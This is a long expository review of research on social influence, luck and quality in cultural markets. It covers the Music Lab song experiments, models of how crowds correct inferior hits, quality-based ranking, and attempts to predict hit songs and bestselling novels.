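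Bourdieu can explain such changes as victories for newcomers, who try to replace the established standards with their own. But then the low standing of popular work is not permanent. He says that autonomy varies between countries and periods, and that French literature has never had more than in the second half of the nineteenth century. A pattern that held among Flaubert's contemporaries may not hold for pop songs on a streaming service, so researchers have to measure the relation between sales and standing separately in each market.

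## The Music Lab experiments on hit songs

The urn and cascade models predict that a hit song might have flopped if the same buyers had started again from zero. Sales data can't test this prediction because a real market has only one history. So in 2004, Salganik and colleagues created a small music market on a website, Music Lab, and ran several copies of it side by side.

### Eight worlds and an independent group

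The market offered 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers took a random sample of about 200 bands from a site where musicians posted their work, removed the more successful ones and asked the rest for a song. A student-radio DJ and a pop music editor recognised none of the bands or songs on the final list.

The 14,341 participants were mostly American teenagers and young adults from a youth website. They saw a menu of band names and song titles, and clicking on a title played the song. Listeners rated it from one to five stars and could then download it free. They could try as many songs as they liked, but the typical participant tried only one and downloaded none.

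The website randomly assigned a fifth of participants to an independent group, who saw only band names and song titles. It divided the rest equally among eight "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero, and participants didn't know that other worlds existed. Each world had about 700 people and the independent group about 1,400.

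Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, with different layouts. The grid experiment had 7,149 participants, who each saw the songs in a random order, with or without download counts. The ranked-list experiment had 7,192 participants and showed the songs in a single column. Participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top, while the independent group again saw a random order.

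### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

A song's success is its market share *m*, its downloads *d* divided by all the downloads in its world:

m_i = d_i / Σ_k d_k

The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every song's share with every other song's. With S songs, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S × Σ_k m_k)

Unpredictability compares the same song in different worlds. For song *i*, it is the average gap between the song's shares in all possible pairs of worlds:

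u_i = Σ_(j<k) |m_i,j − m_i,k| / (W(W − 1)/2)

Here m_i,j is the song's share in world *j* and W is the number of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of u_i over all songs.

Inequality can be the same in every world even when different songs become hits. Suppose three songs get 60, 30 and 10 of the 100 downloads in one world. The gaps between their shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The formula counts each gap twice, so the Gini coefficient is 2 / (2 × 3), or about 0.33. If the same songs get 30, 60 and 10 downloads in another world, the Gini coefficient is still about 0.33, but the first two songs' shares have each changed by 0.3, so unpredictability is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2.

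Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if everyone chose alone. To measure this sampling error, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

### More unequal and less predictable

Later papers give exact figures for both experiments. Salganik and Watts (2009) reported the Gini coefficients in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. Ormerod and Glass (2009) calculated the winning songs' shares in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, and Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) tabulated unpredictability in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*.

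| Result | Grid, random order | List, ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Unpredictability, worlds with counts | 0.8 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |
| Top song's share, independent group | 4.9% | 3.6% |
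| Top song's share, worlds with counts | 5% to 10% | 13% to 19% |

Success was more unequal in all 16 worlds with download counts than in the independent groups. A song's success also varied more between these worlds than sampling error could explain. With 48 songs, the average song's share of downloads is about 2.1%, so a typical gap of 1.3 percentage points in a song's share between two worlds is large. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the ranked list than in the grid, although this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

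Songs that were popular in the independent group did better on average in the worlds with counts, but their market shares were the least predictable. One of them could win far more downloads in one world than in another while staying near the top in both. Middling songs had the least predictable ranks, because their shares were so close that a few downloads could move a song many places. The result for ranks matters more to a developer who uses sales to label the better work in each pair, since many pairs will contain two middling works.

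Ormerod and Glass found that in four of the eight ranked-list worlds, the song with a clear lead after about 5% of the downloads also finished first. These songs had only 7 to 13 downloads at that point. Some may have been ahead because people liked them more, so this doesn't show that luck alone determined the winners.

Salganik and Watts also asked how much a record company would gain from testing songs on independent listeners before release. They measured a forecast's error by adding up the gaps between the songs' predicted and actual shares. A forecast that gave every song an equal share had an error of 0.77 in the ranked-list worlds. Using the independent group's shares as the forecast reduced the error by only 16%, to 0.65.

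### An older audience and false counts

In their 2009 paper, Salganik and Watts also describe repeating the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people, whom they recruited mainly by emailing participants in an earlier study. This was enough people for one independent group and two worlds with counts. These participants were older, more international and more often male than those in the original experiment. They tried about twice as many songs but downloaded only 17% of them, compared with 40% in the original.

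Showing download counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. Success seemed more predictable than it had been among the teenagers, perhaps because people who try more songs are less likely to miss a good one. For this audience, using the independent group's download shares reduced the forecasting error by 38%.

Different audiences favoured different songs, so quality as Music Lab measured it depends on who is listening. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the original ranked-list experiment but came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds. Songs' shares in the two independent groups correlated at only 0.37.

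A song's success with one audience barely helped predict its success with the other. Predicting a song's share among the teenagers from its share in one of the older audience's worlds reduced the error by 2%. Predicting in the opposite direction increased the error by 3%. The two audiences had different tastes, and chance also affected each world differently.

In another experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts showed participants false download counts. They reversed the true popularity order, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded, and then did not intervene further as the 12,207 participants made their choices. Songs that had gained from the switch often became genuinely popular. The best songs recovered in the long run, as Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) recount in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, but the false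 counts weakened the link between popularity and appeal to independent listeners. They also reduced the total number of downloads, as we would expect if people spent more time trying songs they didn't like.

### Trying a song and liking it

A Music Lab participant made two decisions, first to try a song and then to download it. Krumme and colleagues built a model that separates them. In the model, the chance that the next listener tries a song is proportional to

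V × (αA + D)

where V is the pull of the song's position on the screen, A is the attractiveness of its title and D is the number of downloads it has so far. The constant α sets how much titles matter compared with downloads. After listening, the person downloads the song with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the count.

This is a version of the Pólya urn in which songs with attractive titles start with more balls. Krumme and colleagues found that the model fitted best with α at 900 for the grid and 200 for the ranked list. Because the titles' scores add up to 1, download counts outweigh titles after about 900 downloads in the grid but after only 200 in the list. The worlds ended with between about 660 and 1,150 downloads, so titles outweighed download counts for most of the grid experiment, but download counts soon outweighed titles in the list.

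The model closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments, even though it lets social influence affect only which songs people try. Hardesty (2012), in *Finding good music in noisy online markets*, reports that the percentage of listeners who downloaded a given song was also consistent across the versions of the site. But participants' choices of what to try closely followed the counts. Salganik and Watts found that people in the ranked-list worlds had almost a 50% chance of trying the most popular song and about a 5% chance of trying one in the middle of the ranking.

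Seeing download counts may still have affected how much people liked the songs. Krumme and colleagues argue that it didn't, partly because people in the independent group were no more likely to download songs with attractive titles once they had heard them. But nobody in that group saw any counts, so this can't show how people react to them. In the older audience, people who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they tried, compared with 14% in the independent group. The counts may have led them to better songs or made them more inclined to like what they heard.

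The ranked list also makes it hard to separate the effect of counts from that of position, because popular songs had high counts and also appeared near the top. Even in the independent group, which saw a random order, people tried songs near the top more often. The grid experiment avoids this problem, so its smaller effects are a better guide to the influence of the counts alone. Epstein and colleagues cite work by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice as much effect as social influence.

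### Downloads per listen

If social influence mainly changes what people try, total downloads overstate the merits of songs that many people happened to notice. Dividing downloads by listens corrects for much of this. Suppose 500 people try song A and 150 download it, while 50 try song B and 25 download it. Song A has six times as many downloads, but only 30% of its listeners downloaded it, compared with 50% for song B. In Music Lab, songs with higher download rates also tended to get higher star ratings. The correlation was 0.87 in the grid experiment and 0.91 in both ranked-list experiments.

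*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) presents a mathematical model of a site that lists songs by this rate, highest first. In the model, the market becomes fully predictable in the long run. People still follow the crowd, but the crowd now settles on the best songs, which become blockbusters.

The rate is harder to estimate than the total. The average song had only about 50 listens in each ranked-list world. If 40% of those listeners downloaded it, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, too wide to tell most songs apart. The rate also depends on who chooses to try the song. If only death metal fans try a song with a gruesome title, it may have a higher rate than a better song that attracts curious listeners who aren't fans of its genre.

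Separating the two decisions also reveals a weakness in the 2006 definition of quality. Independent participants chose what to listen to from band names and song titles alone, so a song with a dull title got few downloads even if most of its listeners loved it. A song's popularity in that group therefore partly reflects its title. Salganik and Watts later called this popularity "appeal" and acknowledged that it isn't necessarily the same as quality.

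A larger audience might not remove the luck from total downloads. Krumme and colleagues simulated the ranked list with 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500. Downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, so the simulated listeners were finding better songs more often. The differences between worlds almost disappeared when listeners couldn't see download counts, but when they could, the average gap in a song's share of downloads fell only from about 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Salganik told Hardesty that he hoped someone would test these long-run predictions in new experiments. Researchers still disagree about how far real crowds correct an inferior song's success.

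### Replications and a null result

Epstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of AI-generated hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. In 2020, 549 people cast 2,370 votes in 16 worlds. In half of these worlds, the site displayed vote counts and made popular animals larger. In the list layout, this raised the Gini coefficient from about 0.62 to about 0.70 and unpredictability from 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The pattern was similar in the cluster layout.

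These results are less certain than those for songs. Each world had only about 34 voters, because the project attracted fewer people than planned, and the researchers departed from the measure of unpredictability they had registered in advance. People can also take in a picture at a glance, so the study tested only the initial decision about what to pick from many options, not whether people liked something after trying it.

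Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, found no such effect when participants bought songs with real money and had plenty of time to listen first. Star ratings, download counts and recommendations did not influence what they bought. When the researchers made it slightly harder to explore the songs, sales became unequal. *Together We Buy, Alone I Quit*, by Antenore, Leone and colleagues (2018), reports a similar experiment with a small number of songs. Social cues again had no effect on market shares, but they led people to listen to and download more songs.

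Epstein and colleagues point out that Antenore's participants had only ten songs to choose from and worked in a supervised computer lab. They could try every song, so they didn't need other people's choices to help them decide which to hear. That fits Krumme's account, in which social influence affects which songs people try. Payment may also have mattered, because a Music Lab participant lost nothing by downloading a song she didn't much like, while someone spending her own money had a reason to listen carefully.

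Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also affect what people choose. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the songs on sale, so most listeners are more like people choosing from 48 songs than from ten. But real listeners can also hear their friends' opinions, which Music Lab did not allow, and some of those friends will dislike popular songs.

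Language models can be more susceptible to social influence than people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Music Lab with 13 models, giving each simulated participant a demographic profile and favourite genres. Each participant chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When they could see earlier recommendations, models without a built-in reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as the original human participants. Reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people on average, though three were slightly more predictable in the ranked layout. The comparison is rough because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music. But a developer who uses several models to judge stories would have good reason to hide their verdicts from each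 other.

The Music Lab songs were finished before the market opened, so nobody could write one to suit the rankings. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,008 participants chose drawings to build on and then added their own. Those who could see how popular the drawings were tended to build on the popular ones and made less disruptive changes to them. Seeing popularity counts can therefore influence what people create as well as what they choose.

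## Whether crowds correct an inferior hit

Music Lab participants followed each other's choices, but the experiments ended too soon to show whether a song that gets ahead by luck stays ahead. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that such a song usually loses its lead. Quality here again means popularity, because he calls one option better than another if more people would choose it without knowing what others chose.

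Suppose the worse of two novels is ahead in sales. Its share of all sales rises or falls depending on whether newcomers choose it more or less often than earlier buyers did. If 90% of earlier buyers chose it and 80% of newcomers do, most people are still buying the worse novel, but its share is falling, so the next newcomers have less reason to follow the crowd. Social influence can therefore be strong without causing lock-in, where a less preferred work stays ahead because its lead keeps attracting new buyers.

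In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A over B if they decided alone, but 95% of the first buyers happen to prefer A. If later buyers weigh their own taste and popularity equally, 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once there are as many later buyers as early ones, A's share of all sales has fallen to 75%. Only 45% of the next group choose A, so B now outsells A among new buyers, although A still leads in total sales.

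### How long correction takes

To generalise the example, let *q* be the share of people who would choose A alone, *x* its current share and *w* the weight that newcomers put on popularity. The probability that the next buyer chooses A is

(1 − w)q + wx

If *w* is below 1, this is less than *x* whenever A's share is above *q*. The share therefore drifts back towards *q*, and the market never locks in under a linear response like this one. If *w* is 1, buyers ignore their own taste and the market becomes a Pólya urn, in which nothing pulls A's share back towards *q*.

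The drift slows as sales accumulate, because one more purchase hardly changes a large total. After *n* choices, including the ones that created the lead, the next buyer reduces the gap between *x* and *q* by a fraction (1 − w)/n on average. Together, these reductions shrink the gap in proportion to n^(−(1 − w)). To halve the gap, the total number of choices must grow by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − w)), which is 4 when *w* is 0.5, about 10 when *w* is 0.7 and 1,024 when *w* is 0.9.

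Suppose A took its 95% share in the first 1,000 sales. With *w* at 0.5, A loses its overall lead after about 5,200 sales. With *w* at 0.9, A is still certain to lose its lead eventually, but that takes about 3.9 million sales, and most novels stop selling long before then.

Correction also takes longer when two works are close in quality, though the mistake then matters less. If A has 60% of sales and 15% of people would choose it on their own, it loses its lead once total sales have grown by about two-thirds, with *w* at 0.5. If 49% would choose it on their own, total sales have to grow 121-fold.

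### Experiments in which the lead shrank

Van de Rijt checked his condition against earlier experiments in which people saw a misleading or arbitrary majority. In each case below, the proportion of newcomers who chose the popular option was lower than its apparent share.

| What people chose | Popular option's apparent share | Newcomers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Which line matches another, after everyone else gives the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
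| The same, after one person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Which of two urns a ball came from, when most earlier guesses were wrong | 90% | 77% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures or under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding projects with four early donations or one | 80% | 66% |
| Two wines, when earlier ratings mostly favoured the one with added vinegar | 88% | 17% |

The urn experiment by Goeree and colleagues (2007) recreated the conditions for an information cascade by having each person privately draw a ball as a hint. Participants earned money for correct answers, but they still trusted their own ball too much for a wrong cascade to last. The petition and crowdfunding comparisons are weaker evidence because the options in them did not differ in quality. They show that popularity had a modest effect, but not that a better work would have overtaken a worse one.

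Van de Rijt also reanalysed the Music Lab experiment in which participants saw false download counts. The researchers had swapped the counts within 24 pairs of songs, which put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of them. The better song then gained ground in all 20. The song that had been most popular before the swap restarted at the bottom of the list. Among later participants, it still got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, narrowly in one world (75 to 74) and easily in the other (99 to 58). In one of these worlds, its total since the swap remained lower because that total included earlier participants' downloads. Recent sales can therefore be a better guide to quality than total sales.

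Van de Rijt split each world's downloads in the original experiments into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half with the songs' popularity in the independent group. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the ranked list. Equally large samples of the independent group's own later downloads gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.75. He concludes that correction was close to complete. That is true of the grid, but the ranked list was still 0.09 short, and the correlation fell in one of its eight worlds.

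None of these experiments continued until the shares settled, so van de Rijt ran one that did. He recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to choose between two options in seven cases, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. In a control group that saw no counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option, A. About 3,500 other participants saw counts that began with A falsely leading by about 93% to 7%.

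The first 100 of these participants chose A about half the time, and later ones chose it less. B ended up ahead in all seven cases, and A's overall share of real choices, between 34% and 43%, was close to its share in the control group. The crowd corrected itself quickly partly because social influence was weak. Under the linear formula, the early choices imply a weight on popularity of only about 0.3, at which the gap halves each time the number of choices grows 2.7-fold.

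Van de Rijt claims only that popularity eventually puts works in the right order. He accepts that it can exaggerate the differences between them, as it did in Music Lab.

### When people can't see the alternative

Participants in van de Rijt's main experiment saw both options side by side, whereas a book buyer has never heard of most of the alternatives. In another version with about 550 people, he linked each newcomer to two randomly selected earlier participants and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen A, the website automatically recorded another choice of A. This time A locked in for two of the seven cases, one about presidential candidates and the other about environmental proposals.

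Limited exposure has this effect in the example of the two novels. When A has 95% of sales, two random earlier buyers have both chosen it about 90% of the time, and only 9.5% of newcomers see both novels. If 55% of them choose A, as before, then about 95.5% of all newcomers choose A and its lead grows. The same readers would have corrected the mistake if they had all seen both books. Under this arrangement, A's share falls only if fewer than half of the people who see both choose A.

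Van de Rijt therefore suspects that inferior hits last mostly because shelf space, media coverage and word of mouth keep people from trying the alternatives, and much less because people want to conform. If he is right, laboratory measurements of the urge to conform are a poor guide to how well real markets correct themselves.

Word of mouth can also change what people are willing to try. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, studied this on Spotify, where users can follow each other and share playlists. They inferred users' tastes from their playlists and compared similar users to estimate whether following someone led people to adopt that person's artists. The study covered more than a million users, according to a summary by Linköping University (2025), where they did the research.

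Users were more likely to adopt an artist from someone with similar taste, but people with less similar taste introduced them to more unfamiliar artists. People whose tastes partly overlapped with a user's could therefore lead her to music outside her usual range, which Arvidsson and colleagues call wide influence. In their computer simulations, networks with partial overlap in taste produced hits that nobody could have predicted from listeners' initial preferences, while networks of people with identical or completely different tastes did not.

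The estimate of one user's effect on another is based on real behaviour, although comparing similar users can't fully separate influence from shared taste. The unexpected hits appear only in the simulations, and they are not necessarily inferior, because listeners who try an unfamiliar genre may discover that they like it. Van de Rijt defines quality on the assumption that people's independent preferences are the right standard, but wide influence can change those preferences.

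### A jump when an option takes the lead

Under the linear formula, a rise in popularity from 49% to 51% has the same effect as a rise from 69% to 71%. But only the first rise changes which option is ahead, and some people may simply choose whichever is ahead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues (2024) show that this can cause lock-in. They define *M* as the jump in the probability of choosing an option when it overtakes its rival, and *d* as how much more often people choose the better option when the two are tied. Lock-in is possible if *M* is larger than *d*.

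Suppose people choose A 45% of the time when it is level with B, so *d* is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that they choose it 35% of the time when it is behind and 55% when it is ahead, whatever the margin, so *M* is 20 points. If luck takes A's share to 51%, newcomers choose it 55% of the time, and its share rises and settles near 55%. If *M* were only 6 points, newcomers would choose A 48% of the time when it was ahead, and B would catch up.

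A worse work can keep a narrow lead indefinitely if people's response to popularity has a jump in it. A response without a jump can also cause lock-in if it is steep enough, but in the smooth curve that researchers commonly use, almost everyone then ends up choosing the same work.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run for 27 of the 28 questions where *M* exceeded *d*, but for only 5 of the other 29. Much of the evidence for lock-in comes from a 2019 experiment on political opinions, in which Macy and colleagues told participants only whether more Democrats or more Republicans agreed with a statement. That design guarantees a jump, since a tiny majority looks the same as a huge one. A bestseller list that shows only rank also hides the margin.

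The other two experiments showed exact counts, and many of their questions had jumps too. In van de Rijt's experiment, the probability of choosing option A rose by 7 to 23 percentage points around the halfway mark in five of the seven cases. The cases with large jumps also had large differences in appeal, so the better option recovered. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think lock-in would probably have occurred if the options had been more evenly matched. Van de Rijt's seven corrections are therefore weak evidence that a crowd would put two almost equally good novels in the right order. Some of the apparent lock-ins in the third experiment, on trivia questions, may also have been temporary, because its longer runs had only 100 people each.

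### Ranking by quality instead of popularity

A website can influence which work wins by choosing what to put at the top. In Krumme's model of Music Lab, once download counts affect listeners' choices more than titles do, a song's downloads grow at a rate proportional to the pull of its position times the share of listeners who download it. Suppose the top position has twice the pull of the next, and 40% of listeners download song A while 50% download song B. If the site ranks songs by popularity and early luck has put A first, A grows at a rate of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and B at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so A's lead keeps growing. If the site ranks them by the share of listeners who download them, B grows at 1.0 and A at 0.4, so B eventually overtakes A.

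Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015) proved that if a site ranks products by quality in this sense, the best one's market share tends to 100% with probability one. Their theorem assumes that every product's quality is known. It also implies that market share enormously exaggerates differences in quality, because a product only slightly better than its rivals takes the whole market in the long run.

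A real site has to estimate quality as it goes along. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that did this with 1,621 people. Participants saw ten science news stories, read one and could then recommend it. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the stories, each in four separate worlds of about 100 people. They defined quality as the share of a story's readers who recommended it.

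| Order of stories | Recommendation levels visible? | Average share of top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

With the popularity ranking, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of low quality. With the quality ranking and visible recommendation levels, two stories of similarly high quality shared the four wins, and success was significantly more predictable. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that social influence makes markets unpredictable only when a site uses it badly.

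This success depended on information that an ordinary site would not have. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, which gave them about 160 readers per story. One world alone would have had about ten. With so few readers, the margin of error on a recommendation rate would have been about 30 percentage points either way, while the stories' rates ranged only from about 35% to 50%. Pooling also meant that every world with a quality ranking showed the stories in the same order at any given moment, which would tend to make their results alike even if the order had been arbitrary.

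The experiment does support one assumption behind the remedy, since neither a story's position nor the visible recommendation levels detectably changed the share of readers who recommended it. However, the samples were too small to rule out modest effects.

A site may not need to remove popularity from its rankings altogether. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) models users who choose some items by popularity rank and the rest with a probability proportional to quality. The average quality of the chosen items was highest when users made about 40% of their choices by popularity and often looked beyond the very top of the ranking. When they considered only the top few items, those that got ahead early by luck stayed ahead, and average quality fell. Popularity always made the final ranking a less accurate guide to quality,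 even when it helped users find better items. A site might accept a less accurate ranking if it keeps users satisfied, but a developer who wants to use the ranking for training labels needs it to be accurate.

### When creators see what is popular

A crowd can correct an inferior hit only if somebody has made something better, and creators who see what is popular may imitate it instead of trying to improve on it. The drawing experiment in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* had 128 separate chains of small black-and-white drawings, each 60 generations long. In each generation, a participant looked at up to 12 recent drawings, picked one and changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels. Participants tried to make drawings that later participants would pick. In half the chains, they could see how often earlier participants had picked each drawing.

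Visible counts made success more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61 without them, and made the drawings in each market more alike. People built on popular drawings mostly in place of choosing at random, so they did not rely noticeably less on their own judgment of the drawings.

When participants saw counts, their odds of turning a drawing into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and their odds of extending an existing pattern were 18% higher. Popular drawings may simply have been better suited to smaller changes, and the researchers suggest further experiments to check this. Participants never learned how their own drawings had done, so the experiment did not test how creators respond to their own success or failure.

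The researchers measured quality by asking another 486 people to rate the drawings. Over the first 48 generations, raters found the drawings from chains with counts less aesthetic and less creative, but about equally appealing. In the last 12 generations, the aesthetic deficit shrank and may have reversed, though the reversal could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The researchers offer a possible explanation for the reversal. A bold change is quite likely to improve a poor drawing, because it has many faults, but more likely to spoil a good one. Visible counts would then discourage bold changes, which would slow progress early on but protect good drawings later.

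## Predicting hits and bestsellers from the work itself

Researchers have trained programs to tell hit songs and bestselling novels from flops using the recordings or the texts. If a program beats chance on works outside its training data, success depends partly on something other than luck. That may not be quality, because the program might be detecting dance music, which charts more often than jazz, or a famous novelist's style, or a drum sound that was in fashion that year.

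A program's failure to predict hits is also ambiguous, because the program may have measured the wrong features. Social influence probably also limits how accurate any forecast can be, since in Music Lab even a song's popularity among independent listeners poorly predicted its market share.

### Hit Song Science

In 2003 the Barcelona company Polyphonic HMI introduced software, trademarked Hit Song Science, that was meant to recognise hits before their release. Two years later, Dhanaraj and Logan reported that a program trained on songs' sound and lyrics had learned something about their popularity. Pachet and Roy (2008) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Hit Song Science is Not yet a Science* and disagreed with that finding.

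Pachet and Roy used 32,978 songs that trained listeners had described with 632 yes-or-no labels, covering features such as mood, language and instruments. Three of the labels recorded whether a song's popularity was low, medium or high. Pachet and Roy trained programs to predict these three from general measurements of the sound, from Sony's own musical measurements or from the other 629 labels. As a control, they also trained a program on the number of times each letter of the alphabet appeared in the song's title.

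They scored the programs with the F-measure, 2PR/(P + R). P is precision, the share of flagged songs that have the label, and R is recall, the share of songs with the label that the program flags. They calculated the F-measure for songs with the label and for songs without it, and reported the lower result. Otherwise a program that called every song a flop would score well, because most songs are flops.

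| Popularity label | Random guessing | Letters in title | General sound | Sony's measurements | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27% | 32% | 36% | 35% | 41% |
| Medium | 22% | 28% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| High | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Pachet and Roy concluded that the programs had learned practically nothing about popularity. That is true of the hits, but it seems too strong for the other two popularity labels, where programs using the sound or the human labels scored 3 to 9 points higher than those using the letters in the title. The same methods could learn other subjective labels, such as "nostalgic mood", where programs using Sony's measurements scored 48%, compared with 6% for random guessing. Pachet and Roy accepted that better features might still predict popularity.

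Later results are mixed. *Music Popularity* (2018) defined eight measures of chart success and predicted them from audio significantly better than chance, though with room for improvement. On the other hand, the data scientist Hoda Khalil and her colleagues found no significant correlations between acoustic features and popularity in more than 600,000 songs, according to Scientific American's *Can Your Body's Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*

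### Fame and fashion in the British charts

In *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs*, Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) studied more than 500,000 songs released in the UK between 1985 and 2015. They counted a song as successful if it reached the top 100 singles chart. Software had labelled each song on 18 features, including its genre, whether it was danceable and whether the singer was male or female. Songs became less happy overall during the three decades, but those that charted were happier, brighter and more danceable than the rest.

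The researchers trained their program on songs from earlier years and tested it on songs from 2014. The test used all 526 songs in their data that charted that year and a random 526 of the 13,592 that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time. The program was right about 74% of the time using only the descriptions of the music, and about 86% of the time when it also used whether the artist had charted in the previous five years.

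Depending on the year, 51% to 68% of charting songs were by artists with a recent hit, compared with at most 2% of songs that didn't chart. On a test with equal numbers of each, a rule that ignored the music and picked every song by an artist with a recent hit would therefore be right about 75% to 84% of the time. This doesn't settle the argument between Rosen and Adler, because an artist's repeated hits may come from talent or from the fame the first one brought.

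Some of the 74% probably reflects genre. The songs that failed to chart included album tracks of every kind, and classical music and jazz rarely reach the singles chart. But among pop songs, those that charted were also more danceable than the rest, so genre doesn't explain all of it.

Interiano and colleagues infer that musical fashions are short-lived. Of the programs trained on a single year of songs, the one trained on 2013 was best at predicting hits in 2014, and adding decades of older songs didn't help. A developer who used such a program to reward a composing model would have to keep retraining the program, and the model would still learn the previous year's taste.

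### How a program reached 97% accuracy

Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023) reported in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* that they could identify hits with 97% accuracy by measuring listeners' heart activity instead of analysing the songs. Thirty-three people wore heart sensors while listening to 24 recent songs, 13 of which a streaming service had classed as hits and 11 as flops. A company's software converted the heart data into a score called "immersion", which is supposed to combine attention and emotion.

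A simple statistical model using two measures derived from immersion correctly classified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops, or about 16 of the 24 songs. Calling every song a hit would have got 13 right. With so few songs, the model's result could easily be due to chance.

Because 24 songs are too few for machine learning, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial observations that resembled the real ones. They trained a more complex program on half of these and got the 97% result by testing it on the other half. But both halves came from the same 24 songs. The program relied almost entirely on a method that classifies an observation by its nearest neighbours in the training data, and those neighbours could be near-copies of the observation being classified.

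This is an example of data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training data and makes a program look more accurate than it is. When researchers at Princeton University corrected the error, the program did little better than random. They also showed that the artificial data made 100% accuracy possible. Merritt and colleagues had checked their program on the original 24 songs, and it got 23 right, but this was not an independent test because the artificial data came from those songs. They acknowledged that they had no other songs to try and that the program might have overfitted, or learned quirks of these songs that others would not share.

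The neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch told Scientific American that the immersion score needs further validation. The paper doesn't explain how the software calculates the score. Paul Zak, the study's senior author, co-founded the company that sells it.

Participants gave unfamiliar hits and unfamiliar flops almost identical ratings, 4.49 and 4.48 out of 10. But 24 songs are also too few to show that people hearing songs for the first time generally like hits no more than flops.

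A program can also reach high accuracy because its task is easier. In *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features*, Cabansag and Ntegeka (2025) predicted the chart success of 14,639 songs with about 97% accuracy. All of the songs had already appeared in Spotify's American top 200 in 2024, and the program's inputs included their streams and earlier chart positions. It therefore predicted how well a successful song would do from how well it was already doing. Cabansag and Ntegeka report that sound alone still had some predictive power, but a record company choosing among unreleased songs would also need to know how accurate the program is for songs that never chart.

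They divided their songs with a standard train-test split, which usually means at random. A random split can make forecasting look easier than it is. Suppose a surprise hit in March starts a fashion for accordions. Some of the imitators from April and May end up in the training data, so the program can "predict" the March hit from songs that copied it. Interiano's team avoided this by testing on songs from a later year.

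### The style of successful novels

Researchers can analyse the whole text of a novel, whereas most hit-song programs use a summary of the sound. In *Success with Style*, Ashok, Feng and Choi (2013) studied books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older works, and defined success by the number of downloads. In each of eight genres, they compared the first 1,000 sentences of 50 books with many downloads and 50 with few. No author appeared in both the training and the test data, so the program couldn't succeed just by recognising a popular author's style.

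A program that only counted words was right 84% of the time for adventure stories. The best result for historical fiction was 61%, and for every other genre it was between 74% and 82%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Ashok and colleagues tried 15 sets of features and the best one differed by genre. The best single set, based on grammar, averaged 73.5%.

The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out books with a middling number of downloads. The successful adventure stories had at least 100 downloads and the unsuccessful ones at most 17. When they moved these limits to 60 and 55, accuracy fell from 84% to 73.5%, even though the program had more books to learn from. A publisher can't leave out the middling manuscripts, which are often the hardest to decide about.

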